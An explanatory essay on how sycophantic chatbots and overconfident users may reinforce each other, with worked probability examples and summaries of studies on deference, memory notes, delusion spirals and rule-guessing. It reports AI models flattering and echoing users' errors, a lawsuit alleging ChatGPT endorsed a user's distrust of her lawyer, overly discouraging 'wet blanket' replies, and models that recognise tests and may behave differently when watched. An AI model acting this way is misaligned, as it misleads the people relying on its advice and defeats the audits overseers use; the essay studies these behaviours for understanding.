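# Feedback Loops Between Sycophantic AI Models and Overconfident Users in Joint Decisions

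## The loop and its five premises

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence warrants. Language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini show it to varying degrees, and people now bring them decisions about work, money, health and quarrels. Several groups of researchers suspect that the tendency reinforces itself. On their account, the model agrees with the user, the user grows more certain and likes the model for agreeing, and that liking then influences how the model answers. Overconfident users would then get the least correction.

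A lawsuit before a federal court in Illinois involves a decision roughly like this one. A woman had settled a disability claim in January 2024 and wanted to reopen it a year later. Her lawyer told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes what the insurer, Nippon Life, alleges happened next. She uploaded the lawyer's letters to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed that he had. She fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to file a motion to reopen the case. The court denied the motion on February 13, 2025, according to the National Law Review.

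These are one side's allegations. OpenAI, the defendant, replies that its product ChatGPT lacks the knowledge and intent that the insurer's charges require. Even if every detail is true, the case leaves the main question open, because she doubted her lawyer before she used ChatGPT and might have fired him without it.

### Five premises

The suspected loop combines several claims, some of which could be false while the others hold. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, shows how easily these claims can be conflated. The models scored 3.27 for sycophancy on prompts in which users displayed an inflated view of themselves, compared with 1.72 on prompts that proposed something unethical. The audit then describes a cycle in which flattered users return with similar questions and are flattered again. The scores measure only the models' responses, so the claim that users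 return is conjecture.

Taken apart, the claim comes to this:

1. The model's advice leans toward what the user said.
2. The user counts that agreement as independent support and grows surer.
3. The final decision is worse than it would have been with independent advice, meaning advice that would have been the same whatever the user had said first.
4. The user trusts the agreeing model and rewards it.
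5. That reward makes later advice lean further.

The premise that decisions get worse differs from the other four because the loop can run without it. A model could become slightly more sycophantic every month and still leave people better off, if the information it provides helps them more than its sycophancy harms them. A model with a fixed level of sycophancy could also make many decisions worse without any loop.

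*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) proposes a mechanism by which agreement could make a sensible person more certain. If the model picks its examples from what the user's hypothesis predicts, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world, each example will seem to confirm the hypothesis. The user then becomes more certain without getting any closer to the truth.

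A finding about a model that researchers have made sycophantic does not carry over to the model people actually use, so the name and date of the model matter throughout. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarizes experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers told the model to validate people's political views, certainty rose by 4.04 percentage points and extremity by 2.68. Without that instruction, the model did not significantly raise extremity.

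### What the words cover

The definition of sycophancy has changed over a few years. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) begins its history of the term with Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". A year later, Ethan Perez and colleagues noticed language models repeating users' preferred answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues wrote the definition now most widely used, which describes sycophancy as responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

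That wording leaves out cases where the user happens to be right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) covers them by defining a sycophantic response as one that meets three conditions: the user has expressed a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the response moves toward it; and in doing so, the response sacrifices independent reasoning or omits a correction that was due. A factually correct answer can meet all three. This matters for the loop because when a model copies a correct user, its answer is true but worthless as a second opinion.

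Human flattery is a poor guide to sycophancy in AI models. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that a human flatterer wants something, while a model's agreement results from its training data and the objectives its developers optimized. Human flattery also tends to happen in front of other people, who may scoff, whereas a chatbot usually agrees with its user in private.

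In a joint decision, a person exchanges views with a model and then makes the final choice. Psychologists have long studied this arrangement as the "judge-advisor system", in which a judge hears an advisor and then decides.

Trust is the user's belief that the model is capable and honest, whereas reliance is what the user does with the advice. *Trust in automation* (2004), an early review, described trust as guiding reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. But users' reliance fails to match their trust often enough that researchers measure the two separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, notes that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or may trust one highly because it agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), citing earlier work, adds that people may examine an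 AI system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

Raees and Papangelis also warn that the rate at which people and models agree cannot by itself show reliance, because it does not reveal whether the advice changed anything. Sycophancy makes this problem worse. The natural way to detect reliance is to record a person's answer, show them the advice and see whether they switch. When the model repeats the user's own answer, the advice gives them no different answer to switch to. Any effect has to show up in their confidence or in their failure to make corrections they would otherwise have made.

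Approval means ratings, thumbs-up, repeat use and the other signals by which users reward a model. It differs from trust, since a user can rate a model highly because it is pleasant and still doubt its advice, but measures of approval often include trust. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, for instance, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked participants how respectful and trustworthy the model was and how satisfied they felt.

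Overconfidence needs the most care, because the word covers three different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates them with examples from a ten-question quiz. The first is overestimating your own performance, as when a student believes he got five answers right but got three. The second is ranking yourself too high, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. The third is being too certain, whatever your score. When researchers ask people for ranges that are 90% sure to contain figures such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

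These errors don't always rise and fall together. Moore and Healy found that people overestimate their own scores on hard tasks but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which studied people's ability to judge AI-generated video, found that participants on average estimated their own share of correct answers almost exactly but placed themselves 12.8 percentile points too high among their peers. The claim that AI makes people overconfident is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies which error grew.

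On a single question with two options, overestimation and excessive certainty are the same thing. Anyone too sure that absinthe is a liqueur rather than a precious stone also overrates their own performance on that question. That leaves calibration to measure, which is the match between stated confidence and how often a person is right. Someone who is right 60% of the time when they say they are 80% sure is overconfident by 20 points.

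### Loop gain

In positive feedback, a change travels around a loop of causes and returns as a push in the same direction. Whether the change grows without limit depends on the loop gain, which is how much of a small change returns after one pass.

Take a push of size 1 and a gain of 0.5. The first pass returns 0.5, the next 0.25, then 0.125, and the total creeps up to 2 and stops. In general the total equals the original push plus whatever share of the total comes back: total = push + *g* × total, where *g* is the loop gain. Solving this gives

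total = push / (1 − *g*).

The LibreTexts account of climate feedback uses the same formula, but uses the word "gain" for the whole factor 1/(1 − *g*). When *g* is 0.9, a push of 1 adds up to 10. When *g* is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies because the sum grows without limit. At 1.1, for example, the total passes 60 after twenty rounds and keeps growing until something outside the arithmetic stops it. A user's confidence always has such a limit, since nobody can be more than 100% sure.

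A feedback loop can exist and still have a small effect. With a gain of 0.2, an initial push of 1 grows to 1.25, a difference most people would never notice.

The gain of a loop is the product of the gains of its links, so a single weak link can keep it small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra point of leaning raises approval by half a point, and each extra point of approval adds 0.4 points of leaning. The gain is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If leaning had no effect on approval, the gain would be zero, no matter how heavily the company trained on its users' ratings.

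Gain also depends on how sycophantic the model already is. In Naveed and Fain's two studies, with about 200 people each, participants used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions. They rated a version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the default. Versions told to be more sycophantic did not score significantly better than the default. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a company would lose approval by making this model more independent and win little by making it more flattering. But each version had only about 50 users per study, which is few enough to miss a small effect.

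### A fast loop and a slow one

The loop can close on two very different time scales. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe both. (*Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.)

The fast loop runs inside a conversation. The user voices a belief, the model supports it, and the user repeats it more firmly. These messages all stay in the text the model uses to produce its next reply. The loop requires no user ratings, and the model itself does not change. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates one such loop without human participants. In each round, the simulated user's trust becomes 60% of its old value plus 40% of the model's confidence. When trust and confidence are high, three simulated human messages repeat the model's report, and when they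 are low, only one does. None of these messages contains new evidence, so a model that counts them as evidence will drift toward its own earlier opinion.

Evidence from real conversations comes from an extreme group. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 390,447 messages in the chat logs of nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Ten had mostly used GPT-4o and one GPT-5; for the other eight the model is unknown. The paper estimated how much a delusional message from the user or the chatbot raised the odds of another from either, and how quickly that influence faded. The influence accumulates when the next delusional message arrives before the effect of the last has worn off; otherwise the exchange calms down.

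Users influenced the chatbot about four and a half times as strongly as it influenced them, but their effect faded faster. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user, which supports the idea of a loop, at least in this group. This doesn't prove cause, because the method only checks whether one side's messages help predict the other's, and something else in these people's lives could have driven both. Formal models such as the one in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) produce spirals, in which confidence in a false belief keeps rising, even when users are perfectly rational.

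In the slow loop, developers adjust models toward the responses that people rate higher, a process known as preference training, and watch which versions people return to. Dohnány and colleagues argue that raters reward validation because it feels good, and that training therefore makes models more validating. The best-known episode of this kind is OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Each pass through the loop may take weeks or months, and the result reaches all users, including those who never rated anything. A user can escape the fast loop by opening a new chat, but that chat will still use a model shaped by the slow loop.

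The slow loop can matter even though one person's rating hardly moves a model with hundreds of millions of users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using a mathematical model in which one AI system learns from many users and each user learns from it while treating it as an independent source. Each user therefore counts their own opinion twice, once directly and once through the AI. The gain is the number of users multiplied by the weight the AI gives each user's belief and the weight each user gives the AI's belief.

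In the simulations, beliefs settled on the truth at a gain of 0.9, but at 1.1 every run locked onto a false belief. With 100 users, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the gain above 1. The model's users make their own observations, but they never talk to one another or allow for the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities that do not derive from users would work against lock-in.

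### The running example

A small example can put numbers on each premise. A user answers a series of questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Working alone, the user is right 60% of the time and the model 80%. Their mistakes are unrelated, so the model is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the user is. The user always states an answer, hears the model's, and then decides. If the model's advice is independent, 100 questions divide as follows.

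| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 48 | 12 |
| User wrong | 32 | 8 |

The model can help mainly on the 32 questions where it is right and the user is wrong. The two disagree on 44 questions, and a user who always deferred to the model would gain 32 correct answers, lose 12 and finish with 80.

The simplest sycophantic model repeats the user's answer on a fixed share of questions, whether or not the user is right, and gives its own answer on the rest. This share is the copying rate, here one half. At a rate of zero the advice is independent, and at a rate of one the model always repeats the user's answer. The user sees only the model's answer and cannot tell whether it was copied.

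The example overstates how much agreement between a user and a model tells us, because real users and models often share popular misconceptions. This would be true even if the model never copied the user. The example also has the model copy at random, which real models don't do. But it lets us define the slow loop's gain. If the copying rate rises by one percentage point in this round, the gain is the number of points this adds to the rate in the next round, after users respond to the change and the company responds to users.

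## Deference: how a user's error enters the model's advice

In the running example, the model is set to copy the user's answer at a fixed rate, so the loss in accuracy is easy to calculate. At a rate of one half, the model repeats the user's answer on 50 of the 100 questions and is right on 30 of them, since the user is right 60% of the time. On the other 50, it gives its own answer and is right on 40. Its advice is therefore right 70% of the time, down from 80% without copying.

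The damage is greater than that ten-point drop suggests. Of the user's 40 wrong answers, the independent model corrects 32 (80%) and the copying model only 16 (40%). The copying model does better on the user's 60 right answers, wrongly disputing 6 (10%) compared with the independent model's 12 (20%).

| Copying rate | Advice that is right | User's errors the advice corrects | User's right answers the advice contradicts |
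|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 1/4 | 75% | 60% | 15% |
| 1/2 | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

If *c* is the copying rate and *u* is how often the user is right, then

accuracy of advice = 0.8 × (1 − *c*) + *u* × *c*.

Copying the user's answer moves the advice's accuracy toward the user's own, so it does the most harm to the people who most need help. At a copying rate of one half, a user who is right 40% of the time gets advice that is right 60% of the time, while an expert who is right 90% of the time gets advice that is right 85% of the time. The expert's advice is more accurate than the model would be alone, so a test that measured only accuracy would count this as an improvement, even though the expert has lost half of the model's objections, including correct ones.

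### When the model should give way

A user's opinion is evidence, so a model would be wrong to ignore it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the revision. If a question has two possible answers and the user is right with probability *u*, the model should multiply its odds on the user's choice by *u*/(1 − *u*). The user in the running example is right with probability 0.6, so the multiplier is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a model that was evenly split should move to 60% on the user's choice.

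That is rarely enough to justify changing an answer. The user and the independent model disagree on 44 questions in 100, and the model is right on 32 of them. The expert, who is right 90% of the time, would disagree with the model on 26 questions in 100 and be right on 18 of them. If the model had no other information, it would be most accurate if it repeated the expert's answer every time, so the expert would learn nothing from asking.

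A model's shift toward the user's opinion is weak evidence of sycophancy by itself, because the opinion may be a good reason to shift. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate the justified part of the shift from the rest. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end or whether people in a given country would find an act acceptable. They put each question in three ways: with no opinion, with a named stranger who believes the outcome will occur, and with "I believe" in place of the stranger. The last two prompts are nearly identical, so any effect of the opinion as evidence, or of its wording, should appear in both. Any extra shift with "I believe" comes from the opinion being the user's.

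Atwell and colleagues measure movement in log odds, the logarithm of the odds. A few of their results are easier to read as the probability a model would reach from a starting point of 50%:

| Model | After a stranger's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 49% | 76% |

The small Llama model does not move toward a stranger's opinion but moves heavily toward the user's, which looks like sycophancy on any definition. About four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's movement would have occurred for anybody's opinion, but a test without the stranger would have counted all of it as sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini also ended at 60%, about where Bayes' rule would put it if the user were right 60% of the time. The extra movement toward the user was statistically significant in all the models but small in GPT-4o-mini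 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In a side experiment, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 moved toward the user's opinion by 0.48 in log odds when that opinion began "I think", enough to go from 50% to 62%. When it began "I am pretty sure", the model moved by 1.11, enough to go from 50% to 75%. Giving more weight to a confident person is reasonable if confidence tracks accuracy, but an overconfident user's confidence doesn't, and a model can't tell this from a single message. Such a user could get less correction than a hesitant user who is right equally often, even from a model with no tendency to please. However, the experiment covered only one small model, and Atwell and colleagues ran the comparison only to check their wording.

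The stranger is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues concede that mentioning only one person's view may hint at what the user thinks, which would make the extra movement look too small. The extra movement could also look too large, because a user often knows more about their own situation than a stranger whose name was picked from a list of popular first names. Their second measure compares the model's probability with the one Bayes' rule yields from the model's own earlier estimates. That calculation leaves out the opinion, so a model that moved toward a reliable expert by exactly the right amount would score as less rational.

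When the user is an expert, a better comparison would be with a stranger who has the same credentials. If "a cardiologist thinks" and "I'm a cardiologist and I think" move the model equally, it is responding to expertise. Any difference between their effects is harder to excuse.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* defines sycophancy by three conditions. Presenting oneself as an expert counts as a cue, so a reply that agrees with a self-described expert easily meets the first two. The third is met if the reply leaves out something it should have contained, such as a caveat or a relevant alternative. The definition explicitly permits a change of view in response to new evidence. A model that gave its own reading and then explained why the expert's experience outweighed it would seem not to be sycophantic, but one that simply dropped its objection would be, even if the expert was right. This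 definition suits joint decisions well, because an expert can use an objection even when the model goes on to overrule it.

A reply can be courteous without being sycophantic. In one of the paper's examples, a user complains that their advisor is overreacting and says the introduction to their draft is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply praises the draft and suggests checking whether it motivates the problem and anticipates reviewers' concerns. The other agrees that the advisor is too cautious and recommends against spending much more time on the introduction. Both are friendly, but only the second is sycophantic, because its friendliness changed the advice.

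The definition is still hard to apply consistently. Three annotators, two of them authors of the paper, labeled 48 invented exchanges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.67 on the final verdict and 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue.

### Survival rankings with GPT-4o

These tests use prompts that researchers wrote, but Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) traced errors through real conversations in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*. They gave four survival scenarios to 60 people, who were 50 years old on average and had little experience with chatbots. In each scenario, the participant ranked items by importance, discussed the problem with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. Experts' rankings, which GPT-4o never saw, served as the answer key.

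The researchers scored the top six items of each ranking with a measure used for search engines, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top of the list. When GPT-4o had not stated a final recommendation, GPT-5.2 extracted one from the transcript. The researchers checked a tenth of the conversations by hand and found no systematic errors.

People who started with better rankings received better advice. A first ranking that scored 0.10 higher was associated with advice that scored about 0.05 higher (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.08). Participants' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 wrong items, which were items absent from the experts' list. Each additional wrong item was associated with 0.26 more wrong items in GPT-4o's advice (interval 0.05 to 0.48).

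That last figure can be read roughly as the copying rate, *c*, in the running example. There the advice is wrong with probability *c* + 0.2 × (1 − *c*) when the user is wrong and 0.2 × (1 − *c*) when the user is right, a difference of *c*. On this reading, GPT-4o copied about a quarter of the time, but the data are compatible with anything from one time in twenty to nearly half.

The errors also reached the final answers. Koyuturk and colleagues calculated what share of each user's wrong items reappeared in the advice. Advice that repeated all of them was associated with a final ranking score 0.09 lower than advice that repeated none. Once the analysis accounted for these repeated errors, advice that shared more items with the user's list was better, as one would expect when users are often right.

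The experiment had no group for whom GPT-4o gave advice without hearing from the user, so what it would have advised independently is unknown. A user and GPT-4o may each have overrated the same useless item on their own. Some scenarios may also have been harder than others, which would lower the quality of both first rankings and advice. Koyuturk and colleagues adjusted for the scenario when predicting final rankings, but describe no such adjustment when predicting the quality of advice. Either problem would inflate the apparent copying rate. The link to final rankings has a further weakness, since a user who argued hard for a wrong item might hear GPT-4o repeat it and keep it regardless of the advice.

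Halfway through, all participants watched a video about AI that warned them of sycophancy. The 28 people in the control group then learned five general techniques for writing prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for agreement and practiced specific defenses: leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

With the defenses in place, the odds that GPT-4o would put a wrong item at the exact rank the user had given it fell by about three-quarters compared with the control group. But GPT-4o carried over the same share of wrong items as before, and the final rankings did not improve detectably. The defenses' effect on ranking may also be smaller than it appears. On a related measure, how closely GPT-4o's ordering of the wrong items followed the user's, the trained group had started out higher than the control group, so part of its later fall may have been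 a return to normal.

Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that some of this deference may have little to do with pleasing users. Language models tend to reuse what is already in the conversation, so an item the user keeps mentioning becomes more likely to appear in the next reply. The cause makes no difference to someone deciding what to take from a wreck, but it matters for the slow loop, because the repetition may not come from users' ratings and could persist even if a company stopped rewarding agreement.

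The researchers call their results preliminary, and the model they tested, GPT-4o, is several generations old. The experiment makes it plausible that users' errors enter the advice in ordinary conversation, but it doesn't show how often that happens with a current model.

### Memory and long conversations

A user's error can also reach the model from an earlier conversation that the user has forgotten. Many chatbots keep notes about their users and add them to later prompts. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory tools that developers can attach to a model (Mem0, MemOS and Zep). They generated conversations in which a simulated user voiced a plausible misconception, then asked the model a question it would get wrong if it relied on that misconception. They measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer, counting only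 questions it answered correctly with no history.

For GPT-5.2 the results were as follows.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral judgments |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

At least on moral questions, a few lines of notes taken from the conversation did far more harm than the full conversation, which did little. Other models fared no better on these questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8% with Mem0.

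This is probably because the notes record what the user believes but often omit the assistant's reply. With Mem0, the rate was 43.7% when the assistant had originally supported the user's moral misconception and 42.1% when it had criticized it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user conceded the point during the conversation. This puts overconfident users at a disadvantage, because when they reject a correction, the notes often keep their error without the assistant's objection.

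The moral questions came from a collection that excluded controversial norms, so the model was giving up answers on which people broadly agree. This counts against the objection that the model was respecting a preference rather than being sycophantic, even if the notes describe the user's values.

The results on science questions are more encouraging. The full conversation led the model to switch to the simulated user's answer about 40% of the time when the user was right and the model had been wrong, but only 1.5% of the time when the user was wrong and the model had been right. The model was therefore much more selective than the one in the running example, which copies the user blindly. It was presumably less certain on the questions it had got wrong, and justified updating should happen mainly where the model is uncertain. With the notes, the model kept most of this selectivity on science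 questions but lost much of it on moral questions.

These conversations had at most four turns on each side. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected longer ones by having 38 American students use GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models scenarios from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and asked for personal advice both with and without a student's history in the prompt. A language model judged whether each reply found any fault with the person asking.

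Summaries of the user, like those a chatbot's memory might hold, usually had the largest effect. Jain and colleagues found that these summaries increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the summaries made no significant difference, but the raw conversations raised agreement by 25%. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

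Some of this effect does not depend on the particular user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, when the prompt contained artificial conversations that belonged to none of the students. But when Jain and colleagues tested explanations of political topics, the explanations moved toward a student's views only if the model could infer those views from the conversation history. The shift was then a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

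A long history therefore does not always make a model defer to the user, and the choice of model matters at least as much as the length of the history. Stored summaries are more worrying, though the commercial tools that Bensal and colleagues tested may behave differently from the memory that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build into their own chatbots.

### Do newer models defer less?

Newer models aren't reliably less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap*, an audit of Google's models, compared three generations on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is worse. Without special instructions, the average rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. Across all the audit's conditions, the best Gemini 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash's 1.43. The audit's single author used that Gemini 3.0 model as the judge, and the five people who checked its scores included himself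 and three relatives. This makes the audit's comparisons between generations more trustworthy than its exact figures.

Anthropic's recent models offer some evidence of progress. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. The second result matters because a model can correct more of its users' errors simply by objecting more often, which also leads it to dispute more of their right answers. To give more independent advice, a model would have to correct more errors without disputing more right answers.

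The scores behind such statements don't translate into a copying rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit in which one model stages about 4,100 sessions with the model under test, often playing the user, and another scores every transcript on several dozen kinds of behavior. Most transcripts are irrelevant to any given kind, so Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. That finding concerns instructions from whoever deploys the model to make false statements, so it is only weak evidence of how the model treats a user's mistaken belief.

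Models recognize tests, which is a growing complication. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, an analysis of its internal workings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect on behavior. If a model disagrees with users more readily when it detects a test, its audit will overstate how independent its advice is in ordinary use.

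## Confidence: why agreement is mistaken for evidence

Models sometimes repeat a user's own answer as advice, as GPT-4o seems to have done with the survival rankings. The harm depends partly on how the user interprets the agreement. A user who knew that the model was echoing them could discount it. The loop's second premise is that users instead treat it as independent support and become more confident.

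In the running example, Bayes' rule shows how much the model's agreement should raise the user's confidence. Before asking, the user is 60% sure, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. An independent model agrees with 80% of the user's right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so agreement is four times as likely when the user is right. That multiplies the odds by four, to 6 to 1, and the user should now be 86% sure. Counting gives the same figure, since the two agree on 56 questions in 100 and the user is right on 48 of those.

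A model that copies half the time agrees with 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Its agreement is only one and a half times as likely when the user is right, so the odds rise to 2.25 to 1. A user who knows the copying rate should therefore be 69% sure. For any copying rate *c*,

odds after agreement = 1.5 × (*c* + 0.8 × (1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.2 × (1 − *c*)).

| Copying rate | Questions on which the model agrees | User's confidence if they think the advice independent | Share of those answers that are right |
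|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 1/4 | 67% | 85.7% | 76.1% |
| 1/2 | 78% | 85.7% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

At a copying rate of one half, a user who thinks the advice is independent is overconfident by more than 16 points whenever the model agrees. At a rate of one quarter, roughly what the survival rankings suggested for GPT-4o, the user is still overconfident by almost 10 points. This happens even without vanity or wishful thinking, because the user applies Bayes' rule correctly and is wrong only about where the advice came from.

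Disagreement from the copying model is as informative as disagreement from the independent one. When the copying model contradicts the user, it must be giving its own answer, and the user is right on only 6 of those 22 questions, or 27%. When the independent model contradicts the user, the user is right on 12 of 44, also 27%. In this example at least, a user who suspects sycophancy should discount the model's agreement but take its objections as seriously as an independent model's.

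### Why users don't notice

A user who kept count might notice the copying, since an independent model would agree with them on 56 questions in 100 and this one agrees on 78. But this works only for users who know how often they are right. Someone who is right 60% of the time but believes it is 90% would expect an independent model to agree on 74 questions, so 78 would seem normal. They would also be 97% sure of each answer the model agreed with.

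People seem bad at noticing sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave novices two chatbots to help with problem-solving tasks, one more sycophantic than the other. The great majority could not tell the two styles of response apart, and they rated both chatbots as highly reliable.

Experience with a model helps people judge whether to trust it only if they learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a language model, which they had secretly instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong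 model persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading participants.

These models argued for assigned answers, so they were not sycophantic in the usual sense. Users would probably find it even harder to notice a model copying their own view, because they would have nothing to disagree with. They also seldom have a correct answer to check against when making decisions about a job or a quarrel with a sister.

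Even checking advice against the correct answers solves only part of the problem. Suppose the user in the running example checks the copying model's advice for months and learns that it is right 70% of the time. If they still treat it as an independent, though weaker, advisor, they will multiply their odds by 0.7/0.3 when it agrees with them and end up 78% sure instead of the correct 69%. To get to 69%, they would have to track separately how often they were right when the model agreed with them.

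### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, explains how a model can cause this kind of overconfidence without repeating the user's answer or asserting anything false.

The analysis starts with a user who has seen a little evidence and gives each of several hypotheses some probability. The user mentions one of them to a chatbot, choosing each hypothesis with a chance equal to that probability. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the choice and draw its examples from the world, and with enough examples the user's belief would settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from the chosen hypothesis instead, and the user updates as if they came from the world.

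In a hypothetical example, a hidden rule produces red and black cards, with 80% red under rule A and 20% red under rule B. A hundred users each think A is 60% likely, so 60 of them mention A and 40 mention B. The chatbot gives each user one card drawn from the rule they mentioned. Red cards go to 48 of the users who mentioned A and 8 of those who mentioned B, and these 56 people are now 86% sure of A. The other 44 get black cards, and their belief in A falls to 27%. The average belief in A is still exactly 60%.

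This is no accident of the numbers. Across all users, the chatbot produces each example *d* with probability

p(*d*) = Σ p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*), summed over the hypotheses *h*,

and this is also how often the users expected to see it. Bayes' rule makes p(*h* | *d*) × p(*d*) equal to p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*). Adding that up over all possible examples gives back p(*h*), the belief they began with. Examples that arrive exactly as often as people expected cannot shift their beliefs on average, whatever the truth is.

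Individual users do become more confident if the chatbot keeps dealing from the same rule, even though the real rule has no influence on the cards. After ten cards, a typical user who mentioned A has seen eight red and two black. Each red card multiplies the odds on A by four and each black card divides them by four, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 6,000 to 1. Users who mentioned B become almost as sure of B. The average is still 60%, but now about 60 people are nearly certain of A and 40 are nearly certain of B.

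The average stays the same only because users mention hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 mentioned their favorite, A, the average would reach 74% after one card and keep rising. Many real users probably do mention their favorite first, so a group with a shared misconception could grow more confident in it.

### Guessing a rule with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on a puzzle introduced by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 suggests narrower rules such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence.

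The instructions to GPT-5.1 varied between groups. If someone guessed "increases by 2", the confirming version might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, while the disconfirming version might offer 2-8-14, which fits only the true rule. The random version used a fixed list of even numbers regardless of the guess, and the default version had no instructions about how to choose.

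| Sequences from GPT-5.1 | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People given random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default model. The default model also left participants about as confident as the version instructed to confirm their guesses.

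The changes in confidence allow a rough estimate of how overconfident the default group was. Ratings in the random group fell by 56.8 points on average, so they must have averaged at least 56.8 at the start. If the default group started at a similar level, as random assignment makes likely, its members finished more than 60% sure on average, though only 6% of them were right. Most of that overconfidence came from the participants themselves, who already had it after seeing only 2-4-6. GPT-5.1 added only about 5 points. It did more harm by failing to show them the sequences that would have lowered their confidence.

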